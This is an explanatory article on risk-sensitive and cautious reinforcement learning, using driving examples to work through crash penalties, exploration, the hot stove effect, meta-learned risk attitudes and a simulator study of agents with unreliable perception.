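# Risk-sensitive and cautious behaviour in reinforcement learning agents under uncertainty

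## What caution means for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, which are numbers that a designer assigns to events, such as a positive number for reaching a destination and a negative one for a collision. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Most of this work aims for the highest average reward, which is usually good enough for choosing advertisements or playing a video game. It is less suitable for driving a car, because a good average can include a few terrible journeys. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) repeats the argument that passengers and regulators will take little comfort from hearing that a self-driving car typically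 avoids crashes. They would find it more convincing that its makers designed it to act conservatively even in unlikely situations, even if this made it somewhat slower or less versatile. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is an attempt to train agents to make that trade-off.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of distances to nearby cars, and picks an action, such as braking. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a similar loop for robots as "See-Think-Act", and points out that each action influences what the robot observes next. For example, a driver who slows down before a blind corner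 has more time to look, as well as a softer impact if there is a collision.

One run through the loop from start to finish is an episode, for instance a journey that ends at the destination or in a crash. The total reward over the episode is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further power of a number γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

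Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives figures that show the effect of discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so discounting already favours speed. With γ at 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent in effect looks about two seconds ahead. A crash four seconds away would then count for roughly 13% of its nominal penalty, which alone can make an agent reckless.

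Many methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. It predicts the return that will follow an action, and training uses its predictions to judge which actions the policy should take more often. An ordinary critic outputs only the average return. A prediction of 8 could therefore mean a guaranteed return of 8 or a mixture of good outcomes and a rare disaster. An agent that chooses by average return alone treats the two as equal, so it is risk-neutral. Risk neutrality is the default, because the standard objective in Murphy's overview is the expected sum of rewards.

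### A choice between two speeds

Suppose that an agent has only two options for a stretch of road. Driving fast returns 10 if all goes well and −90 if the car crashes, and the probability of a crash is 2%. Driving slowly always returns 7. The average return of driving fast is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 9.8 − 1.8 = 8

and 8 is more than 7, so a risk-neutral agent drives fast. It goes on doing so although one journey in fifty ends in a crash. For a general crash probability p, the average return of driving fast is 10 − 100p, which equals 7 when p is 3%. Below 3% the risk-neutral agent drives fast and above 3% it drives slowly.

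A 3% chance of a crash on every journey would be intolerable on a real road; the numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The threshold comes entirely from the rewards. If the designer had scored a crash at −990 instead of −90, the break-even point would fall to 0.3%, and an agent trained on averages would be ten times as demanding about safety with no change to the training method. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend working out such "indifference points" for any reward function and comparing them with the risk that people would accept. This is the third of their eight proposed sanity checks. They applied the checks to reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and report that most of the functions, and often all of them, fail the tests in the first three. Some of the apparent need for risk-averse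 training may therefore come from badly chosen crash penalties.

### Three things a driving agent can be unsure of

The example assumes that the agent knows what situation it is in and how likely a crash is. Real agents often know neither, and they face three kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies.

Outcome uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is chance in the world itself. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give the example of a car accelerated repeatedly with the same force. It reaches a different speed each time because of many small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. More data improves the estimate of how much the speed varies but does not make the next attempt predictable. In the two-speed example, the 2% is outcome uncertainty, and an agent still faces it after driving the road a million times.

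Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is the agent's lack of knowledge about its world, and more data of the right sort reduces it. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) describe a driving agent that has trained only on normal traffic and then meets a speeding driver. The agent has no basis for predicting what happens next, but it would have one if it had trained on speeding drivers. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) require that any estimate of model uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and should be higher in environments very different from that one.

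Observation uncertainty is doubt about whether the sensors show the true state of the world. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), Stanford engineer Mykel Kochenderfer gives the example of a van that blocks the view of a pedestrian. *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty* (2018) lists other sources, including sensor noise, object-detection errors, and weather that shortens sensor range. Further training cannot reveal a pedestrian behind the van, but a view from another angle or another sensor might. Training data can still teach the agent how far to trust its sensors. Badings and colleagues note that a robot can estimate a sensor's noise level more accurately by taking more measurements.

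The borders between these kinds of uncertainty are not firm. Hoel and colleagues count a car that may or may not emerge at an intersection with a blocked view as outcome uncertainty, although the car is already either there or not. Their classification makes sense for the critic, because the same observation sometimes leads to a good return and sometimes to a crash, which looks exactly like chance in the data. But the agent can reduce this uncertainty by creeping forward to look round the corner, whereas it can't reduce the uncertainty of a die roll. *JUCAL* (2026), a work on classifiers, similarly notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and objects that researchers use the two standard terms in different ways, for more concepts than two terms can distinguish.

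More data does not always remove model uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not due to chance remains however much data the agent collects in normal operation, but disappears after a single observation obtained in another way. As a rough illustration, a million miles of gentle driving may not show how a car behaves in an emergency stop, but one such stop on a test track could. The kind of data an agent gets therefore matters to its designer as well as the amount.

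An agent can also be unsure without being in danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tested how closely the two are related in a robot that had to avoid obstacles, using the disagreement between several learned models of the robot's motion as the measure of model uncertainty. The correlation between disagreement and collision risk was below 0.15. In open space, with no obstacle within 1.5 metres, it was 0.04, and in the conditions that produced most of the collisions it was negative. Eight times as much training data cut the models' prediction error from 3.42 to 1.47, but the collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%. A robot that slowed down wherever its models disagreed would have slowed down largely in the wrong places, though this result comes from one environment and one way of measuring uncertainty.

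### Caution as a response to the situation

Caution means giving up speed or task completion, in response to the situation, to make harm less likely or less severe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) use the example of a self-driving car that meets a snow-covered road for the first time. The tyres grip less well and the road looks unlike any in the training data, so both the danger and the car's uncertainty increase. A natural response is to slow down, but they argue that current learning algorithms do not learn to do this by themselves.

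The words "in response to the situation" rule out uniform slowness. Suppose that half of all roads are clear, with no chance of a crash, and that on the other half driving fast leads to a crash 4% of the time. Three policies then do as follows:

| Policy | Average return | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 8 | 2% |
| Always slow | 7 | 0% |
| Fast on clear roads, slow on the others | 8.5 | 0% |

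The agent that always drives slowly is over-cautious, because it is no safer than the one that adapts and earns 3 fewer points on clear roads. A test on dangerous roads alone would not show this difference. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) applies the same principle to a single case, stating that when something blocks the view of a crossing, an approaching car's speed should depend on the amount of uncertainty on the road.

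A risk-neutral agent would also choose the adaptive policy in the table, provided that it can tell the roads apart, so caution does not require risk aversion. Risk aversion is a preference that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2020) expresses this preference through a utility function, U(x) = e^(βx)/β, where x is the return and a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. In the original choice, with its 2% chance of a crash, an agent with β = −0.005 values driving fast as highly as a certain return of about 7.4, and it still drives fast. At β = −0.01 the equivalent falls to about 6.6, and the agent drives slowly, even though the road is the same. Other measures, such as the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), express risk aversion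 differently.

Risk aversion can also fail to make an agent cautious. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe a task in which an agent earns 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly and nothing for a mistake, or can take an eleventh action that always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing. The eleventh action is then the sensible choice, yet a conventional agent picked it less than 2% of the time. Aversion to outcome uncertainty would not have helped, because the rewards in this task involve no chance and the agent's uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

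When the uncertainty is about the model, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply the utility function to the average return under each candidate model instead of to the return of each journey. In what Rigter calls a robust approach, which is more drastic, the agent maximises the average return under the worst of a list of plausible models. If the designer knows only that the crash probability lies between 0 and 4%, driving fast has a worst-case average return of 6, so the robust agent drives slowly. This approach needs no estimate of how likely each model is, but Rigter notes that one very improbable model on the list can determine the agent's behaviour everywhere and worsen performance in the vast majority of cases.

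A hard safety constraint is a limit fixed in advance, for example that no action may carry a crash probability above 1%. If driving fast carries a 2% chance of a crash, the limit forbids it however large the reward, but if the chance is 0.5%, the limit has no effect. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) describes safe reinforcement learning as the study of how to optimise performance while respecting such constraints or otherwise limiting unsafe behaviour. Mohammedalamen and colleagues object that constraints require somebody to define the safe states or actions beforehand, and that nobody can list every hazard of a realistic application. This is a good reason not to rely on constraints alone, but they are still useful for the hazards a designer can name, and a cautious policy can operate within them.

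Caution can also mean staying close to a known baseline policy, as it does in one variant in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020). An agent that is cautious in this sense will still be reckless if its baseline is. In the paper's test on a simulated grid, the baseline came from a task with a penalty of 5 for entering a certain region. When a later task removed the penalty, the agent that stayed close to the baseline still avoided the region, while a newly trained risk-neutral agent did not. Whether it still made sense to avoid the region depends on why the penalty was removed.

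### The designer's decisions

The designer of a cautious agent has to make several choices in order, because each limits the next. The first step is to check what ordinary training already achieves, since a risk-neutral driving agent may slow down in most of the right places if the penalty for crashing is set sensibly. The designer then decides how the agent should handle observations it cannot trust, because no risk preference will help an agent that mistakes a blank camera image for an empty road. Next, the designer chooses a measure of risk and how much weight it gives to the worst outcomes. The designer also needs an estimate of the agent's own uncertainty, often taken from disagreement within an ensemble (several networks trained separately on the same task), and must decide which kind of uncertainty the agent should act on. Only after these choices is there a definite objective for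 training the policy. During training, the designer also chooses whether the level of caution stays fixed or changes, because an agent that is too cautious from the start may never try the actions it needs to learn about. Training data will not cover every situation, so the agent also needs a response to unfamiliar ones, such as slowing down, handing over to a simpler backup policy or asking for help. Finally, the designer tests the agent on clear roads as well as dangerous ones.

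## The caution that ordinary training already produces

An agent that maximises only its average return can still learn to drive cautiously. The most direct cause is a large penalty for crashing. Caution can also come from the random actions the agent takes while learning, or from unlucky early outcomes that make it avoid an option permanently. A designer needs to know which cause is responsible, because caution from random actions can disappear when the agent stops taking them, and caution from unlucky outcomes may be directed at an option that doesn't warrant it.

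### The size of the crash penalty

In the choice between two speeds, the break-even crash probability was 3% with a crash scored at −90. To see how it moves with the penalty, let L be the gap between the 10 for a safe fast journey and the return after a crash. With a crash probability of p, driving fast returns 10 − pL on average. This equals the 7 from driving slowly when

p = 3 / L

The 3 is what a successful fast journey gains over a slow one. A larger penalty therefore lowers the danger that a risk-neutral agent accepts:

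| Return after a crash | Gap L | Break-even crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| −90 | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| −990 | 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| −29,990 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| −2,999,990 | 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Reducing the reward for speed works too. If driving slowly returned 8.5 instead of 7, every threshold in the table would halve.

Most published reward functions are near the top of this table or off it. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return. This can easily happen when a car earns points for progress. If a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points and a crash loses 40, a car that crashes halfway finishes with 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a parked car has none.

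If the penalty rises to 150, a crash returns −100 and the agent is indifferent between staying parked and a 50% chance of arriving safely. That amounts to one crash every 15 kilometres. The designer would need a penalty of about 10 million points to require a million kilometres per crash. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have scored at least as well by driving as by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world standards.

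A much larger penalty for crashing is the obvious remedy, but it can stop an agent from learning to drive at all. Early in training, the agent crashes so often that standing still is the best policy it has found, and it doesn't improve by standing still. Knox and colleagues partly accept this objection, but reply that the designer can start from a reasonably competent policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

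Designers also use other reward terms to make agents careful. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, classifies speed penalties as a safety measure and describes small bonuses for every time step without a collision. Neither is a good substitute for a crash penalty. A speed penalty slows the car on clear roads as well as dangerous ones, whereas a crash penalty lets the agent learn where slowing down is worthwhile. An agent can collect the collision-free bonus indefinitely by staying parked. Knox and colleagues point out that the lane-change penalty in one of their reward functions would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

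### Random exploration and the cliff

An agent has to try some actions that look inferior to find out which ones work. Under a common rule, ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated return. These random actions can be dangerous, and some training methods take that into account.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto demonstrate this in the Q-learning section of their standard textbook, using a grid four cells high and twelve wide. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every ordinary step. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps, while a safer route along the top row takes 17.

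Sutton and Barto compare two methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in cell s, and both adjust it after every step. If the step earned a reward r and led to a new cell s′, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new cell and γ is the discount factor (1 in this example). SARSA moves it towards

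r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one.

With ε at 10%, the agent takes a random step downwards 2.5% of the time, since there are four directions. The chance of passing all ten cliff cells safely is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so about 22% of trips along the edge end in a fall. (The start cell adds a little more, because a step to the right from there also leads off the cliff.) Q-learning's estimates leave out these falls, because taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will choose the best action from the next cell onwards. Q-learning therefore learned the better route, along the edge, but the agent kept falling off during training. SARSA's estimates include the falls, so it learned the safer path and collected more reward during training.

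SARSA's caution depends on the amount of exploration. The edge path saves 4 points compared with the top row, and an agent that counts its own slips has to set this against the cost of falling:

| Random actions (ε) | Trips along the edge that end in a fall | Average cost of falls before reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 29 points |
| 5% | 12% | 13 points |
| 1.6% | 4% | 4 points |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |

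When ε is below about 1.6%, the edge path has the better average, even counting the falls. Sutton and Barto note that both methods would end up with the optimal path if ε were gradually reduced.

This kind of caution is useful while a real machine is learning. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on SARSA, gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where a random step could be dangerous even if the best route passes close by. The caution is less useful after training. If the designer freezes the policy that SARSA learned at 10% exploration and then switches off the random actions, the agent is over-cautious. It still takes 17 steps, four more than the shortest route, although it can no longer slip.

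If the slips came from ice or wind instead, they would be part of the environment. Q-learning's estimates would then include them too, and the caution would not fade as ε fell. An agent that trains with faulty sensors can learn to drive defensively for much the same reason.

The maximum in Q-learning can also make an agent too bold. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent can stop at once for a reward of 0, or move to a second state with many possible actions. Each of those actions has an average reward of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent has tried each of ten such actions once, the best will seem to be worth about +1.4, just by luck. Q-learning at first strongly favoured moving to the second state, and it never entirely lost that preference. Double Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one set of estimates and values it with another, was almost unaffected.

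### The hot stove effect

An agent's own choices determine which experiences go into its averages, and this can bias it against risky options. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a stove again, even a cold one.

Suppose a learner chooses between a safe reward of 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it values the gamble at its most recent result. It starts with the gamble and repeats it until it loses. Its estimate of the gamble is then −1, so it switches to the safe option, which gives no new information about the gamble, and it never switches back. Half of such learners stop after the first draw, half of the rest stop after the second, and only about one in a thousand is still gambling after ten. Stopping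 doesn't lower their average reward here, because both options average 0. But they would stop just as quickly if a win gave +3, even though the gamble would then average +1.

A longer memory slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Among learners that average all their payoffs and gamble until the average falls below zero, about 8% are still gambling after 100 draws. The same thing can happen to an agent choosing between the two speeds if it knows that driving slowly returns 7, starts by driving fast, and keeps a running average of the results. A single crash within the first 33 journeys pulls that average below 7, and the agent then drives slowly for good. If the chance of a crash is 2% on each journey, this happens to 49% of agents, even though driving fast is worth 8 on average under the designer's rewards.

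Some random exploration does not remove the bias. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy learners whose exploration shrinks over time but never ends. They proved that when the best option has a fixed payoff and the alternatives have payoffs spread symmetrically around their averages, the probability of choosing the fixed payoff approaches 1, even if a risky option is equally good on average. The learner tries a risky option often while it looks good, so its estimate changes quickly. Once the option looks bad, the learner tries it only when exploring, so the estimate can stay too low for a long time. In their simulations, the bias also persisted for a long time when the risky option was slightly better, with payoffs between −1 and 1.2 against a safe 0.

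The strength of the effect depends on the learning algorithm's settings. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated a choice between a certain payoff of 1 and a risky payoff that averaged 1.5. The result depended on the learning rate, which is the weight on the latest payoff, and the "inverse temperature", which is how consistently the learner picks the option that looks best. In the long run, learners preferred the worse, safe option whenever the product of the learning rate and one plus the inverse temperature exceeded 2. With an inverse temperature of 7, a learning rate of 0.5 gives 4 and leads to risk aversion, while a rate of 0.1 gives 0.8 and does not. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner persist longer with options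 that really are bad.

A more direct correction is to give the learner the information it misses by avoiding an option. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, notes that experimenters control the effect by showing people what the other option would have paid, or by allowing or requiring them to sample both. This is fairly easy in a driving simulator, where a designer can replay the same traffic at a different speed, but much harder on a road.

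Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections that need no extra information. The first gives unlikely actions more weight by dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing the action that produced it. A payoff from an action with a 5% probability is then multiplied by about 4.5. This made the learner risk-neutral between two equally good options, one of them with a fixed payoff, provided that it explored enough. Dividing by the probability itself, the standard way to remove bias from the estimates, would multiply the payoff by 20. In simulations, this overcorrected and made the learner risk-seeking. The second correction adds a bonus to options that the learner has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to √(log t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the learner has chosen the option. In any given round, it is about seven times as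 large for an option with 10 tries as for one with 500. A large enough bonus restores risk neutrality among any number of equally good options.

Removing the hot stove effect may expose the opposite error. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that people who learn from experience robustly tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are, since a small sample often contains none. Fujikawa asked 42 students to choose 400 times between a guaranteed 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. They took the gamble, which has the higher average, 48% of the time, and he suggests that this tendency and the hot stove effect roughly cancelled out.

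A driving agent's sample of journeys can also be too small to include a crash. If each fast journey has a 2% chance of a crash, about half of all agents will complete 34 of them without crashing. Until an agent crashes, its estimated value for driving fast is 10, so a crash score of −990 has no more effect than one of −90.

### Teaching an attitude to risk through experience

If biased experience can make an agent risk-averse by accident, a designer might bias that experience on purpose. Researchers at DeepMind tried this with meta-learning, in which an agent with a memory trains on many tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one.

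Ordinary meta-training produces risk-neutral agents. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that their agents behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal ones on prediction tasks and on repeated choices between uncertain payoffs. A Bayes-optimal agent acts as if it had assigned a probability to every task it might be facing and updated these probabilities as evidence arrived. It picks the action with the highest average return under those probabilities.

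Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, point out that such an agent is risk-neutral because it ignores the spread of returns. It is also neutral about ambiguity, their term for situations in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, which is close to model uncertainty. The agent treats its own estimate of a probability exactly like a known one.

People facing unknown odds don't seem to act on a single set of probabilities. In a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, someone avoids an urn with unknown contents, perhaps because they expect it to hold mostly losing red marbles. If red then becomes the winning colour and green the losing one, the same belief should make the urn attractive, yet people still avoid it. No single estimate of the urn's contents explains both choices. Some theorists consider this irrational, while others answer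 that it makes little sense to act confidently on made-up probabilities.

Grau-Moya and colleagues made agents sensitive to risk by changing how often the agents met different outcomes in training. The training environment generated several possible next states and chose one with probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the agent's own estimate of a state's value. When β is negative, low-value states come up more often than they naturally would. In the example of the two speeds, setting β to −0.01 would raise the crash probability during training from 2% to about 5.3%. Driving fast would then return 4.7 on average, so an agent that maximises average return would learn to drive slowly. For small β, the method is roughly equivalent to adding β times the variance of the outcomes to their average.

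Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method on choices between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles gave a reward of +1, red −1 and white 0, and in the tests one urn held only white marbles. Agents trained with β = −1 mostly chose the white urn, and agents gambled more as β increased. With β = 0, which is ordinary training, agents were close to risk-neutral but not exactly so. The researchers suspect this deviation comes from either noise in training or the tendency to overestimate values that also affects Q-learning.

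To be sensitive to ambiguity, the agent needed a way to recognise unfamiliar things. The researchers first trained an ensemble of 20 networks on red, green and white marbles. They then trained a separate policy to choose between urns using only the average and spread of the ensemble's estimates. This training included blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble. The researchers tested the agent on yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the policy. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the networks' estimates differed. The agent increasingly avoided such urns if blue marbles had carried a reward of −1 in training, and increasingly chose them if the reward had been +1 or more.

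The same happened in a small grid where agents walked and collected marbles. Agents with bad experiences of novelty picked up fewer marbles of an unknown colour. They also collected slightly fewer of the good green ones, because avoiding the unknown marbles hindered them.

The experiments used urns and small grids, which are much simpler than traffic, but they show that an agent can learn a general response to unfamiliar things and apply it to something it has never seen. The response depends on how encounters with unfamiliar things turned out in training. A driving agent that met mostly harmless surprises in its simulator might learn to continue at full speed when it doesn't recognise what is ahead.

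## Training with unreliable observations

A driving agent in a simulator usually receives perfect information about nearby cars, so it can learn to trust its observations completely, but real cameras and object detectors miss things. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which describes work towards putting a simulator-trained policy on the streets of Tartu in Estonia, states that training must include hidden objects and detection errors if the policy is to work in practice. Training with such faults makes an agent more careful. It is less clear whether telling the agent when its sensors are failing also helps. In one experiment, an agent given this information finished fewer journeys than one without it.

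### What an empty view means

An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations leave out something that matters to its decisions. Chess is fully observable, because both players see the whole board, but most card games are not. Researchers usually model partially observable environments as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The latest observation alone may not be enough to choose the best action, so the agent needs the history of its observations, or a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world given that history.

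Suppose that a car is ahead 20% of the time. The sensor misses it 10% of the time in good conditions and 50% of the time in bad ones, such as fog, and it never reports a car that isn't there. If the sensor misses a fraction m of cars, the chance that a car is ahead when the sensor shows nothing is

P(car | nothing seen) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

This chance is 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4%, in good conditions and 0.10 / 0.90, or 11%, in bad ones. If the two conditions are equally common and the agent can't tell which one holds, the chance is 0.06 / 0.86, or 7%.

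Assume also that driving fast towards an unseen car always ends in a crash. With the rewards from the choice between two speeds, driving slowly returns 7 and the break-even crash probability is 3%, so the best choices are as follows:

| Sensing conditions | Chance of a car after "nothing seen" | Average return from driving fast | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.4% | 7.6 | Fast |
| Bad | 11% | −1.1 | Slow |
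| Unknown | 7% | 3.0 | Slow |

The uninformed agent always drives slowly, while the informed one does so only in bad conditions. When the sensor shows nothing, the informed agent earns 7.27 on average and the uninformed agent earns 7, but the informed agent crashes 1.2% of the time and the uninformed agent never does. Both agents are risk-neutral, and the informed one uses its knowledge to take a risk that increases its average reward.

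The uninformed agent's compromise can also be reckless. An agent that can't recognise bad conditions always drives fast if they make up less than about 6% of its experience. It does so even in fog, where the chance of a crash is 11%. If bad conditions make up 5%, telling the agent about the conditions would cut its crash rate when the sensor shows nothing from 2.9% to 2.3%. The mix of conditions in training therefore affects whether the information makes an agent bolder or more careful.

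Sometimes being able to tell the conditions apart would not change what the agent does. With a crash scored at −990, both chances would be far above the break-even point, so the agent would drive slowly either way. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that doubt about an object matters only if resolving it would change the driving decision. Their planner, which does not use reinforcement learning, simulates several plausible versions of the scene and compares the resulting plans. It queries a slower, more capable model only when the answer is likely to improve the plan. Compared with querying at fixed intervals, this halved unnecessary queries and raised the rate of successful journeys by more than 6%.

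An agent that remembers past readings can do better than one that reacts to a single reading. In bad conditions, if the sensor's misses are independent, the chance that a car is present falls from 11% after one empty reading to 5.9% after two, 3.03% after three and 1.5% after four, so the agent could speed up after the fourth. Looking again from the same place does not help, though, if a van is blocking the view. Memory can also help an agent judge its sensors, since a car that vanishes and then reappears suggests a fault.

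### An experiment with invisible cars

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas in the CARLA simulator. The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without colliding. Two cars ahead braked periodically, and another car followed the agent.

At each time step, the agent received a reward that depended on its current speed and the time elapsed. It earned 100 points for reaching the end within 7,500 steps. If it collided, ran out of time or failed to cover at least 3 metres in 500 steps, it lost 50 points and the episode ended. A harmless delay could therefore lose the agent as many points as a crash. A discount factor of 0.999 per step separated the two penalties to some extent. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is about 36 points for a crash after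 330 steps and almost zero for running out of time after 7,500 steps.

The researchers trained each agent for two million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how far the policy can change in each update. They tested each candidate policy from the run on 20 validation episodes and kept the best one. The policy acted on one observation at a time and had no memory of earlier ones.

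There were five perception cases. In the normal case, the agent saw every car. In the other four, cars still on the road were missing from its observations: the car behind, the nearer car ahead, both cars ahead, or all three. A mixed condition switched between the five cases at random, with each lasting 50 to 400 steps.

The first agent trained with a full view throughout. The second trained in the mixed condition, with no indication of when its perception was wrong. The third trained in the same condition but received a signal that showed which parts of its perception were unreliable. This signal was always correct because the experimenters created the faults. The experimenters then ran 60 test episodes in the mixed condition and 60 in each separate case, except the one in which only the car behind was invisible. In the table, speed is distance divided by time, and some completion rates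 were calculated from the reported differences between agents.

| Test condition | Agent | Distance (m) | Time spent braking | Gap to car ahead (m) | Speed (m per 100 steps) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | Trained with full view | 141 | 57% | 23 | 4.4 | 85% |
| | Uninformed | 137 | 62% | 29 | 4.1 | 70% |
| | Informed | 125 | 57% | 24 | 4.9 | 60% |
| Nearer car ahead invisible | Trained with full view | 44 | 15% | 25 | 13.4 | 0% |
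| | Uninformed | 98 | 58% | 32 | 6.0 | 3% |
| | Informed | 94 | 53% | 30 | 5.7 | 0% |
| Both cars ahead invisible | Trained with full view | 44 | 17% | 25 | 13.3 | 0% |
| | Uninformed | 103 | 62% | 32 | 4.7 | 10% |
| | Informed | 96 | 52% | 29 | 6.3 | 2% |
| All cars invisible | Trained with full view | 43 | 17% | 25 | 13.2 | 0% |
| | Uninformed | 46 | 95% | 110 | 0.6 | 2% |
| | Informed | 80 | 83% | 78 | 1.3 | 0% |
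| Mixed | Trained with full view | 53 | 22% | 23 | 9.6 | 0% |
| | Uninformed | 133 | 70% | 38 | 3.5 | 58% |
| | Informed | 116 | 57% | 29 | 4.6 | 33% |

The agent trained with a full view could not handle faults. When it couldn't see the cars ahead, it drove about three times as fast as usual and crashed after about 44 metres. In the mixed condition, it finished none of its 60 episodes.

Training with faults made the uninformed agent defensive. In its 60 mixed episodes, it braked more than three times as often as the first agent and kept a longer gap, and it finished 35 of them. Its caution did not improve its results when it had a full view, where it finished 70% of episodes, compared with 85% for the first agent.

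The informed agent adapted more to the situation. In one mixed episode, it slowly dropped back when cars ahead were invisible, and closed the gap to between 10 and 15 metres when it was informed that only the car behind was invisible. Across the mixed episodes, it braked less, followed more closely and drove faster than the uninformed agent. The abstract describes the informed agent as generally completing its task faster while taking account of risks, but does not mention that it finished only 20 of its 60 mixed episodes, while the uninformed agent finished 35. The informed agent also finished fewer episodes in every other condition.

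Most of these failures were probably crashes. The informed agent's mixed episodes lasted 2,516 steps on average, so fewer than 20 of the 40 unfinished episodes can have reached the 7,500-step limit. The rest must have ended because the agent crashed or, less plausibly, moved too slowly.

The size of the speed gain is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. For the mixed condition, the table comparing the two agents lists the informed one as 1.12 times as fast as the uninformed one, but the speeds listed for each agent separately imply a ratio of 1.41. The informed agent's listed speed is the same in the mixed and full-view conditions, so the mixed-condition value may be a copying error. Dividing distance by time gives a ratio of 1.32, which is probably the best estimate.

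In the sensor example, information led to more crashes but a higher return. Here the informed agent earned 16% less reward than the uninformed one in the mixed condition, although Grabowsky and colleagues consider this difference within the normal spread of results. An agent can always ignore a signal, so the best informed policy should score at least as well as the best uninformed one on the training objective. Training therefore probably didn't find the best informed policy.

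Discounting may explain part of the shortfall. The 100 points for finishing are worth about 8 at the start of a journey of 2,500 steps, but only about 2 at the start of one lasting 3,800. An agent that learns from these discounted values may accept more risk than a plain sum of rewards would justify.

Luck in training may also explain the difference. The researchers describe one training run for each agent and mention no repeats with different random seeds, so another run might reverse the order. Chance in the 60 test episodes also adds some doubt. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an agent needs to encounter faults during training than that a warning signal helps or harms it.

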